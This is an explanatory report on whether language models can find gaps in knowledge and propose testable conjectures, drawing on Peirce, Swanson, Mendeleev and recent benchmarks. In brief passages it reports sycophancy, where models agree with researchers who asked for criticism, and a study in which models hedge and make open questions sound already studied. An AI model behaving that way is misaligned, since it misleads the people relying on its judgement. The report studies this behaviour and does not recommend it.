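# Can large language models find gaps in knowledge and fill them with new conjectures?

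## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, including code and mathematical proofs, after training on a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Because a model's initial training consists almost entirely of what people have already written, researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it can add to human knowledge or only rearrange it. The disagreement covers two easily confused abilities, which are answering a question that people have posed but failed to answer, and identifying something that nobody knows and proposing a claim about it that is worth testing.

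### Model gaps and field gaps

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, and Kalai could have supplied it. If someone asked the same model what makes up dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, nobody could supply the correct answer and no archive would contain it.

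The birthday is a *model gap*, something that people know but that a given model has not learned. The right response is to look the answer up, or to abstain if that fails, because a guess is no help when the real answer is available. The composition of dark matter is a *field gap*, something nobody knows yet. A search can't find the answer, and "I don't know" is correct but adds nothing to what the field knows. A more useful response is a conjecture labelled as one. For example, dark matter may consist of a certain hypothetical particle, and if it does, a certain kind of detector should register a signal.

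*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on what models know, states the distinction formally. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of question-and-answer pairs that express it. In a model gap, such pairs exist, but for every pair the model gives the right answer a probability below some threshold. In a field gap, the set is empty because nobody can write the answer down. A single wrong answer does not establish a model gap, because models often fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another.

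For model gaps, the survey recommends retrieving the missing fact from outside or training it in. For field gaps, it recommends refusing to answer or asking the user to clarify. Its examples of field gaps are mostly ambiguous or controversial questions, and it does not include conjecture among the remedies. That advice is reasonable for a public chatbot but not for a scientist, whose work is to pursue questions the field has not answered. The survey also reports that existing methods for teaching refusal do not separate the two gaps, so models refuse questions they could have answered after a search. A model that failed to separate them in research would offer conjectures on questions that handbooks already answer.

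### How a language model works

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer works through a huge collection of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters. Over many repetitions the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. It also picks up the errors and biases of its sources, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* warns. The training text ends at a date called the *knowledge cutoff*.

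Pretraining produces a probability distribution over texts. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the computer follows the same chain and draws each token at random according to its probability, a step called sampling. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", so repeated samples agree. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the probability is spread over many dates, so three samples can easily give three different dates.

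This word-by-word procedure does not prove that a model can only repeat its training text, though people sometimes think it does. Kalai and colleagues point out that any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten mathematically as a series of next-word predictions, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A useful model also has to give some probability to texts that nobody has written. A program that only reprinted its training documents would make no errors of its own, but it would be a poor model of language. These systems therefore routinely produce new sentences, but whether any of those sentences contains new knowledge is a separate question.

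The second stage, post-training, changes which answers the model is likely to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. One side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *A practical risk framework* treats this as a particular danger in research, because a scientist who presents an interpretation and asks for criticism may get agreement instead. Where a program can check the answer, as with much mathematics and computer code, developers can reward correctness directly rather than human approval.

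By 2026 the trained model was often only one part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widespread use of extra computing at answer time, which lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. It also describes progress on agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with less human oversight. Many such systems include a *verifier*, which is anything outside the generating step that checks an output, such as a proof checker, a program run or a laboratory experiment. A good verifier can pick out one right guess from a thousand wrong ones. A discovery credited to "an AI" may therefore depend a good deal on the checking and on the people who set it up.

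### Unfamiliar questions and calibration

A question is *out-of-distribution* for a model when it is unlike the data the model was trained on, so that learned regularities may not hold. For example, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented two-part species names, with "NA" as a permitted answer. The names look like real ones, which invites an ordinary reply, but no such microbes exist. About a third of the replies treated the species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The full-sized GPT-5 did slightly worse than its nano version, at 2.5%, so size alone did not determine the rate.

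Some field gaps are close to the training data. For example, a chemist may want the boiling point of a compound that nobody has made yet, when handbooks list the boiling points of many similar compounds. A familiar pattern is probably enough to predict the answer. Other open questions may have answers unlike anything in the record, and a model's success on the chemist's kind of question is little evidence that it can answer those.

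*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a model gives to claims and how often those claims are true. If a model gives each of a hundred claims a probability of 80% and about eighty prove true, it is well calibrated on that set. Calibration is weaker than knowledge. A program that gives every day of the year a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated about strangers' birthdays, but it can't identify anyone's birthday. Confidence does not guarantee truth either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, in which case the error comes from something the model learned. Calibration matters for conjectures because labels such as "likely" and "a long shot" are informative only if they correspond to different rates of success.

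### A working definition

The standard for judging whether a model has added to knowledge should require more than new text but less than genius. In this report, a claim is *epistemically constructive novelty* if it is new, addresses an identified gap, and adds to knowledge because people can test it and it passes.

"New" means new to people. A model that reconstructs a theorem from a forgotten journal fills a gap in its own knowledge or its user's, but at most reminds the field of a known result. Requiring a gap excludes trivia. A computer can multiply two forty-digit numbers that no one has multiplied before, and the product will be new and true, but nobody needed to know it. Requiring testability excludes claims that would fit any outcome.

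Most conjectures, including human ones, fail the last condition, and how conclusively a conjecture can meet it depends on the subject. A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, while an experiment that turns out as predicted supports a hypothesis but usually doesn't rule out every rival.

The definition deliberately leaves out who identified the gap and how the claim was produced. If a mathematician poses a problem and a model solves it, the solution qualifies, but it is not evidence that the model can find such problems itself. A lucky guess also qualifies if it survives. The process still matters for understanding what models are capable of, and an older vocabulary is useful for describing it.

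### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) divided inference into three kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he took an argument made of a rule, a case and a result, and derived the three kinds by changing which part is the conclusion. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of reasoning in language models, uses a browser error as its everyday example. The same example can illustrate all three kinds of inference.

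| Inference | What one starts from | What one concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Web pages never load when the Wi-Fi is down. The Wi-Fi is down. | This page will not load. |
| Induction | The Wi-Fi was down on ten evenings. No page loaded on any of them. | Web pages never load when the Wi-Fi is down. |
| Abduction | Web pages never load when the Wi-Fi is down. This page does not load. | The Wi-Fi may be down. |

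If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. The induction generalises from a sample, and the eleventh evening could prove it wrong. The abduction infers a possible cause from an effect, but the actual cause could be a crash of the website's own server. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) note in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* that, by the rules of deduction, abduction commits the textbook fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is useful because it gives the user a reason to check the router.

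Deduction can contribute to novelty even though its premises already contain its conclusions, because people do not see everything that their premises contain. A finished proof of an open conjecture is entirely deductive, and it can meet every condition of the working definition.

Peirce nonetheless called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In his mature account, science begins with a surprising observation, and abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain it. Deduction then derives further consequences from the hypothesis, and induction, in a widened sense, tests them by experiment. If the consequences fail the test, the inquirer uses abduction to form another hypothesis.

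Igor Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a difficulty with this account. Peirce's schema for abduction has two premises, that someone observes a surprising fact C and that C would be a matter of course if A were true. It concludes that there is reason to suspect A. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise. Somebody must therefore have thought of A before the inference starts, so the inference cannot be the source of A.

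Frankfurt also rejected the weaker view that abduction only selects the hypotheses worth testing, because endlessly many hypotheses can account for any given fact and abduction would not narrow them down. Douven replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and that only a handful may pass this stricter test. This reply makes selection workable again but does not explain where A came from.

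Salimi and colleagues split abduction into hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection, and find that research on language models often tests only one of these but calls it abduction. For example, a model that picks the best of four listed explanations has demonstrated only selection. Generated hypotheses also differ in how new they are. "The Wi-Fi may be down" draws on familiar causes, whereas the first person to explain disease by germs had to introduce a new kind of cause to medicine.

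### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between how an idea arises and what justifies believing it. They usually call these the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*, terms that go back to Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the distinction to the nineteenth century, when the view spread that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone came by it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that every discovery starts with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". He did not consider this thought a wild guess, because it came only to a prepared mind. The discoverer still had to bind the known facts together under the new conception, sharpening both in the process, and then verify the result.

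Many twentieth-century philosophers went further and held that ideas originate in a leap that follows no rules and is a subject for psychology, not logic. That view has become less common. Philosophers now draw on cognitive science and computing to study how new ideas form, but they still disagree about how much of an idea's development counts as part of its discovery.

Given this distinction, the fact that a language model produced a conjecture by sampling a probability distribution is no reason to think it false, just as it would be no reason if someone had dreamed it. The same test applies to every conjecture, whatever its source. But passing the test does not show how the conjecture arose, or whether the same process could produce another one like it.

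This is why the question is still open in December 2026. Models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked many of the proofs, so there is little left to dispute about justification in those cases. But people had posed those problems, some of them generations earlier, and had already developed the concepts needed to state them. It is much less clear whether models can find equally worthwhile questions, or originate new explanatory concepts that change the questions researchers can ask. Some critics hold that language models cannot perform abduction at all, while others expect the ability to come with larger models or with a component that present systems lack.

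## Combining what is known and conjecturing something new

Critics who say that language models only recombine what they have read assume a boundary between synthesis and conjecture. *Synthesis* combines known claims to show what they jointly imply. A *conjecture* goes beyond what the evidence settles and proposes something to test. Three cases help locate the boundary: a treatment for cold fingers, a missing chemical element and the idea of a negative number.

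### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold and the skin turns white. In 1986 Don Swanson proposed, based on his reading, that fish oil might help. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for biomedical discovery, he started with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

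Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern, in which one set of articles shows that A influences B and another shows that B influences C. If neither set cites the other and later authors do not cite them together, the link from A to C may have gone unnoticed. Their claim is only about the printed record, since someone may have thought of the link privately. Synthesis can also count against a claim. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, includes hidden refutations among the things that may lie unnoticed in print.

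Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledge that the chain does not prove that A affects C. A chain can also conflict with direct evidence. In another of their examples, clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an indirect chain by which it could worsen patients' thinking. Their software listed words shared by the titles in two literatures, but someone who knew the subject still had to judge which links were meaningful.

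Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil against an olive oil placebo in 32 patients with Raynaud's. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they report that the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31 to 46 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of the trial as support for the method. The trial provides modest support, because it was small and the chain alone gives no reason to expect that only one form would respond.

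Swanson combined known findings to reach a new conjecture, so his case falls on both sides of the supposed boundary between synthesis and conjecture. Together, the two literatures imply that fish oil changes the blood in the opposite direction from the abnormality in Raynaud's patients. They do not imply that the patients will get better, which only a trial could show.

### Empty places in Mendeleev's table

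In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of the elements in order of atomic weight, in which similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. Some places in the table had no known element. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, point out that the 1869 paper already had question marks at weights of 45, 68 and 70. Mendeleev described the three missing elements in detail in 1871, and other chemists later found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

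*Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that Mendeleev's method was to interpolate from neighbouring elements. For scandium he relied mainly on calcium and titanium, whose atomic weights are 40 and 48. The midpoint is 44, the weight Mendeleev gave. The true value is just under 45.

Averaging the properties of calcium and titanium is easy, but nobody has a reason to do it unless they already believe that an element belongs between them. Mendeleev's bold step was to treat the periodic law as a definite theory, whereas his rivals, he insisted, had treated it as a working hypothesis. The law implied an empty place, and the averaging described the element that would fill it.

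The same confidence also led Mendeleev to make wrong predictions. Stewart counts eight successes and five failures, and traces all five failures to Mendeleev keeping to his columns where the lanthanides, a run of similar metals, interrupt the pattern. His table also lacked the entire column of noble gases, such as argon, and interpolating between the existing columns would not have revealed it.

### A concept that no text contains

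The blogger Andy Masley finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had implied that they exist. Suppose the text contains only the counting numbers, so three minus five has no answer. Every worked subtraction in the text then fits the rule that one can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one.

To invent negative numbers, someone has to stop treating "you can't take a larger number from a smaller one" as a fact about subtraction, and introduce new numbers that give "three minus five" an answer. This is a *representation change*, which means introducing new entities or variables to state an explanation, rather than searching among the existing ones. Swanson did not need a representation change. Mendeleev's periodic table was arguably one, but he only had to use the table to predict scandium.

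### Four proposed tests

Each of the following tests could distinguish a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. The table applies them to the three cases.

| The idea is new if | Fish oil for Raynaud's | Scandium | Negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| no text in the data states it | New | New | New |
| nobody could derive it from the data | New | New | Unclear |
| it lies outside the interpolation region | No agreed way to tell | Not new | Depends on the space |
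| it needs new vocabulary | Not new | Not new | Not new, strictly |

A test that only requires a claim not to be stated in the training data is too easy to pass. Masley asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, and the answer was about half a billion. Probably nobody had said so before, but the estimate only requires looking up two prices and dividing.

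**Not derivable from the data.** Under this definition, a claim is new if the statements in the data do not logically entail it. This wrongly excludes Fermat's Last Theorem, which followed from accepted axioms all along but remained a conjecture for more than 350 years because nobody had found a proof. The definition also counts idle guesses as new. For example, no publication entails that fish oil cures stammering, but that is no reason to take the idea seriously. Even "the sun will rise tomorrow" counts as new, because past sunrises do not guarantee another.

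**Outside the interpolation region.** This test comes from geometry. Treat each example in the data as a point x₁, x₂, … x_N in a space with one dimension for each measured feature. A weighted mixture of the points has the form

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where every α is between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1.

All such mixtures together form the *convex hull* of the data. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. Predicting at a point inside the hull is *interpolation*, and predicting at a point outside it is *extrapolation*.

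*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why this test does not single out anything remarkable. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Real data behaved similarly. A trained network reduced photographs from the ImageNet collection to 512 numbers each, and even when only 30 of those numbers were kept, only about 1% of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million old ones. The test therefore counts an ordinary new photograph of a dog as extrapolation, even though it counts the prediction of scandium, one of the most admired in chemistry, as interpolation.

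Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the hull in two. If the weights may take any value, including negative ones, as long as they add up to 1, the mixtures fill the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the data. Ord reserves "extrapolation" for generalising to points in that space but outside the hull, and calls generalising to points outside the space *hyperpolation*.

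For example, suppose scientists have measured a quantity only along the line y = 1 and found that it equals √(x² + 1). They want its value at x = 3, y = 4. If y makes no difference, the answer is √10, or about 3.2. But the 1 in the formula could be y², which equals 1 everywhere on that line. The formula is then √(x² + y²), which describes a cone, and the answer is 5. Ord favours the cone because its formula has no arbitrary constant, which makes it simpler than the formula for the line. Infinitely many other surfaces fit the line, but a measurement at the new point would test whether the cone is right. Ord compares this step to abduction and suggests that hyperpolation could be a mathematical model of abduction.

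However, the definition is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the original measurements had differed even slightly from y = 1, they would span the whole plane, and the same step to the cone would no longer count as hyperpolation. The geometry also assumes that the extra dimension is already given. Ord allows for cases in which the scientist adds a variable that was not in the data, but then most of the invention lies in thinking of that variable. Frankfurt's objection to Peirce applies here too, since the formal account starts after somebody has had the idea.

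Whether a new idea is a simple extrapolation from known ones depends on the space chosen to represent them. For example, −2 is a simple extrapolation from 1, 2 and 3 on a number line that continues to the left of zero, but such a line already contains the negative numbers. Inventing them meant extending the line that way.

A conjecture can introduce a new word without identifying a new thing. During an eclipse in 1869, observers saw an unexplained green line in the light of the sun's outer atmosphere. Its supposed source was later named coronium, and Mendeleev put it in his 1904 periodic table as a gas lighter than hydrogen. The light actually came from highly ionised iron.

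A new concept may not need new words. Mathematicians can define negative numbers using only counting numbers and addition. They write (3, 5) for "three minus five" and treat pairs (a, b) and (c, d) as the same number whenever a + d = b + c. By this rule (3, 5) equals (1, 3), and both are what we call −2. The older vocabulary was enough to state the definition, but someone still had to see a reason to treat such pairs as numbers.

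### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity avoids some of these difficulties because it is based on how a new idea affects the existing range of ideas. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe her three kinds in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. *Combinational* creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, the range of ideas that a field's rules allow. *Transformational* creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were previously inconceivable.

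Proposing fish oil for Raynaud's was combinational, predicting scandium was exploratory, and introducing negative numbers was transformational. These labels fit individual steps more easily than whole discoveries, because one discovery can contain two kinds of step. Mendeleev reorganised chemistry with his periodic table, then explored the table to predict scandium.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that agents built on language models have achieved combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity. They discuss a new formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found by simplifying a series of expressions, identifying a pattern in them and proposing a general rule. They class this as closer to extrapolation than to hyperpolation, which seems right. That does not make the result trivial, since Mendeleev became famous for the same kind of work.

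Their explanation for the limit is less convincing. They argue that because a language model is a probabilistic model of human language, sampling from it can't produce anything that departs from what exists. But a probability distribution over texts also covers texts that nobody has written. Ord's discussion of evolution suggests another reply. Mutation changes DNA at random, yet over three billion years it has led from single cells to eyes and wings, because the environment selected among the small changes. So sampling does not rule out radical novelty as long as something selects among the samples. Whether language models achieve it depends on how often they produce a useful departure and on whether a verifier or a person can recognise one.

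Ord's 2024 evidence about language models, their apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science, is out of date. Transformational creativity is also hard to test for. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that whoever designs a test with a hidden extra dimension has to think of that dimension first, which is already much of the creative work. They expect that the clearest evidence would come unprompted, for example if an agent started a new style of art or way of programming.

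### Extending a pattern and explaining it

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the important difference is between extending a pattern and creating an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that people create scientific theories by guessing at what lies behind their observations and then criticising the guesses, not by generalising from the observations. He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for what it explains. The Greek myth that attributes winter to the goddess Persephone's yearly absence would work as well with a different goddess who was absent for a different reason. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, and it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the north has winter.

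In a 2012 essay, Deutsch used the calendar to illustrate the difference. He had seen years that began with "19" on thousands of occasions, without exception. He was not surprised when they began with "20", because he knew how people number years and therefore when the pattern would end.

Mendeleev's record supports part of this view. The periodic law described how chemical properties recur, but it did not explain why or show where the pattern would break. The explanation came later, from the arrangement of electrons in atoms. As Stewart notes, the lanthanides disrupt the table because their electrons occupy a further type of orbital. Such an explanation could have prevented the five failures. But the three famous predictions succeeded without one, so extending a pattern can add to knowledge.

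The distinction does not settle whether machines can create explanations. Deutsch thinks a computer could in principle do so, because he thinks a suitable program could reproduce anything a brain does, but he says nobody understands how to write such a program. To conclude that a language model can't explain anything, we would need separate evidence that training on text, much of which consists of explanations, can only teach a model to continue patterns in a shallow sense.

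Masley makes a similar distinction but starts with the lower standard. He defines knowledge as justified true belief, which the avocado-toast estimate satisfies, as would the result of two web searches. By that definition, models can clearly create new knowledge. But the estimate falls short of epistemically constructive novelty, because nobody needed the answer.

Masley suspects that when people deny that models create knowledge, they mean that models do not create new concepts. He partly agrees, because he thinks that training rewards a model for staying within the concepts people already use, and that this may prevent it from reaching full human intelligence. This is plausible, but Masley offers no test of it. Training on human text also exposes a model to many accounts of how people revised their concepts, so the effect could go either way.

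### Judging the result and judging the process

Some of the disagreement is about what qualities a discoverer needs. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, but most people would not say they made a scientific discovery. Ganapini thinks current AI systems are in a similar position.

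Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed some regular "scruff" in the output of a radio telescope. She could not explain it, and others later determined that it came from a pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. Almost everyone agrees that she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery does not depend on deep expertise. On their account, a discoverer either reveals a gap between observation and existing knowledge, as Bell Burnell did, or bridges a gap already identified. Palaeontologists bridged such a gap when they searched the Canadian Arctic for a creature between fish and land animals and found the fossil *Tiktaalik*.

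Their main AI example is a system that used a language model to write rules for packing items into bins when the items arrive one at a time. An automatic evaluator scored the rules, and the best ones went back to the model as examples. After about a million rounds, the system had a rule nobody had considered before, which packs bins tightly but avoids leaving small, useless spaces. The other example is an imagined future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures.

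This is a good argument for crediting the bin-packing result as a discovery, but in both examples people had specified the gap in advance. Duede and Friedman offer no case in which an AI system revealed one. The Bell Burnell case also proves less than they want. She lacked the expertise to interpret the signal, but noticing that it was odd and continuing to investigate also took ability. The account must require something like these abilities to exclude the farmers, who also uncovered something unexpected.

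Franceschelli and Musolesi avoid choosing by separating two views of creativity. On the *functionalist* view, creativity depends on whether the output is new, surprising and valuable, and on the *ontological* view it depends on the process, its surroundings and the creator. They argue that current agents do fairly well on the functionalist view but, on the ontological view, lack motivation of their own, intentions, and learning that continues from one episode to the next. In the philosophy thesis *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, Moody (2025) similarly distinguishes creative products from creative producers, who also need purpose, understanding and judgement.

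The functionalist view is the relevant one for deciding whether a claim adds to knowledge, but the ontological view matters more for predicting what a system will do when nobody has given it a problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research suggesting that people are more creative with problems they find themselves than with problems others give them. A system with no interests of its own and no lasting memory of its failures may be poor at finding such problems, even if it solves assigned ones very well. A program could keep a record of failed predictions and return to them without experiencing anything, so finding problems may not require the consciousness that Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest is needed for full creativity.

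### Human ideas have antecedents too

A reader who commented on Masley's post objected that people do not create concepts from nothing either. Einstein and Jackson Pollock had predecessors, and negative numbers developed gradually. If human ideas are also recombinations, it seems unfair to criticize a machine for recombining.

The objection succeeds against anyone who requires a new idea not to draw on earlier ones, since few or no human discoveries would meet that standard. It also shows that "recombination" means little until someone says what the parts are. Every English book recombines the same 26 letters, and every genome recombines the same four chemical bases, but nobody concludes that all books or all animals are unoriginal. A critic who says a model's output contains nothing new has to specify what isn't new about it, such as its sentences, its methods or its concepts.

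But the objection does not show that models and people recombine in the same way. An idea can build on earlier ideas and still change them, and whoever first treated "three minus five" as a number did more than place subtraction next to debt. Ord adds that how creative a work seems depends on what its creator had already seen, and a language model has been trained on far more text than any person could read. An idea that strikes an expert as original may therefore differ only slightly from an obscure document in the training data, whereas a student would have had to work out much more to reach the same idea. A single striking idea is also little evidence of how varied a model's ideas are, which researchers have to measure separately.

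A shared reliance on old material also doesn't explain how anyone picks out the rare combination worth keeping. A program can score a packing rule within seconds, and a clinical trial can test fish oil within months. A new concept is harder to judge. The concept of negative numbers, for example, yields no prediction that an experiment could check, and its value became clear only as people found uses for it.

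## Finding what is not known

Mendeleev's table had no column for the noble gases, although Henry Cavendish had probably already collected a little of one. In 1785 he passed electric sparks through air until its nitrogen combined with oxygen. A tiny bubble remained, no more than 1/120 of the nitrogen, and nobody pursued it for about a century. In 1892 Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from air was slightly denser than nitrogen made from ammonia, and he wrote to a journal asking chemists to explain the difference. He and William Ramsay eventually traced it to a new gas, argon, which had also made up most of Cavendish's bubble.

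To identify this gap in the field's knowledge, Rayleigh had to know what chemists had established, including that a pure gas has the same density whatever its source. He also had to notice that his measurements didn't fit, and judge that the mismatch mattered even though a difference of about half a percent might have been a weighing error. Cavendish had noticed a bubble of gas left over in his experiment, but took it mainly as a sign that nearly all of the nitrogen was one substance.

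### Knowing what others have established

Language models can miss papers that matter for a particular question. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools against a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The best of five search tools found 42 of the review's 102 articles, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79, so much of the problem was access to papers rather than the models themselves.

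Three tools made a different error when they were given all 102 articles to read. They correctly identified the 18 that dealt with the plume in substance, but they also counted between 40% and 79% of the other 84, which mentioned it only in passing, as substantive. A tool that makes this mistake will overestimate how much a field has covered.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a similar bias in the advice that models give researchers. Zyskind took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models, kept those papers out of the search results, and asked six systems whether anyone had studied the questions. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said no for 98% of the questions, but it plainly called the question open in only 8% of its ordinary replies. Usually it hedged, for example by calling the question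 open but saying that earlier work had done most of it. For every system, the two rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with much more data on each user. When given the full paper, the same model confirmed that it differed from the question in several key ways.

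A model that always answered "no" would also do well on 40 open questions, but the six systems were 89% to 99% accurate on a separate mixture of studied and open ones. They seem to identify open questions correctly but then obscure that judgement in their answers. Closely related papers contribute to this hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, hedging fell from 61% to 33% of answers. More capable models judged more accurately but hedged more. A simple template that put the yes-or-no judgement first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper left unanswered, raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%.

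### Gaps that texts state, imply or omit

Some gaps are easy to find because authors state them. In 1987, biologists who had found a strange series of repeats in a bacterium's DNA wrote that nobody knew their biological significance. The repeats later became famous as CRISPR. Other gaps are unstated but can be inferred from the text.

In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both kinds of gap, which they call *explicit* and *implicit*. An implicit gap may be a missing link in a chain of claims, a finding that might not hold outside the study's conditions, or an unreconciled conflict between results. For example, if a compound improves a biomarker in mice, but that biomarker is a poor guide to how human patients fare, it is unknown whether the compound helps patients.

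The models extracted explicit statements of gaps from 286 paragraphs of biodiversity assessments, in which annotators had labelled 657 gaps. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1 score, 0.83, and GPT-5 scored 0.79. F1 combines the share of a model's extractions that are correct with the share of labelled statements it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Papers on COVID-19 were harder, because gaps often appeared as a numerical contrast or an anomaly, without a phrase such as "remains unknown". GPT-5 found 64% of the labelled gaps in those papers, and seven models together found 80%.

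The test of implicit gaps used 212 paragraphs from biomedical articles. The researchers hid the end of each paragraph, which stated what research should do next. Each model had to propose the missing claim, cite the evidence for it, and explain the connection. A smaller language model then checked whether the proposal and the hidden statement implied each other. GPT-5 succeeded on 179 paragraphs, or 84%, while Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, succeeded on 23%. The prompt included three worked examples. Without them, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements and unsupported speculation.

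The scoring was lenient. A proposal counted as a match if the probability of mutual implication was above 0.4, and a model could make several proposals but needed only one match. A bigger limitation is that a person had already noticed each gap and written the paragraph to lead up to it. The result shows that large models can follow an argument to a gap at its end, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice a gap in material that wasn't written to lead up to one.

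Salem and colleagues also gave GPT-4o complete papers and asked 18 of the papers' authors about the gaps it inferred. About 83% agreed that the gaps were real, and 56% fully agreed that they were still open. This goes further than restoring a hidden sentence, but every paper leaves many things unknown, so a real gap may not be worth studying. The 18 authors rejected 35% of the research directions GPT-4o proposed, mainly as infeasible.

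Some gaps appear only when someone compares several texts, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. *SGHA* (2026), which describes a system for finding research problems, calls only these gaps "novel". The system separates them from gaps that experts already know, and discards solved problems and trivial remarks such as "this method has limitations". A language model does this sorting, so its accuracy is limited by the model's knowledge of the field.

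Other gaps cannot be inferred from any text. For example, no one in 1967 could have learned about the "scruff" in Bell Burnell's telescope records by reading published work. A system must have access to observations to find such gaps, and researchers can test whether it finds them by planting anomalies in simulated worlds.

### From a gap to a research question

A scientist who has found a real and important gap still has to work out what to do next. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) distinguishes three stages. A *gap* is a missing piece in the literature, such as an unresolved disagreement or an untested assumption. A *research question* turns the gap into something scientists can investigate, without committing them to a method or an answer. An *idea* is a proposed method for answering the question.

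One of their examples starts from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. One gap the paper leaves is whether a similar search could help outside board games, where no fixed rules determine who is winning. A later paper addressed the question of how to build tree search into the training of language models, so that the models get feedback on each step of their reasoning and not just on the final answer. A specific training algorithm that does this would be an idea.

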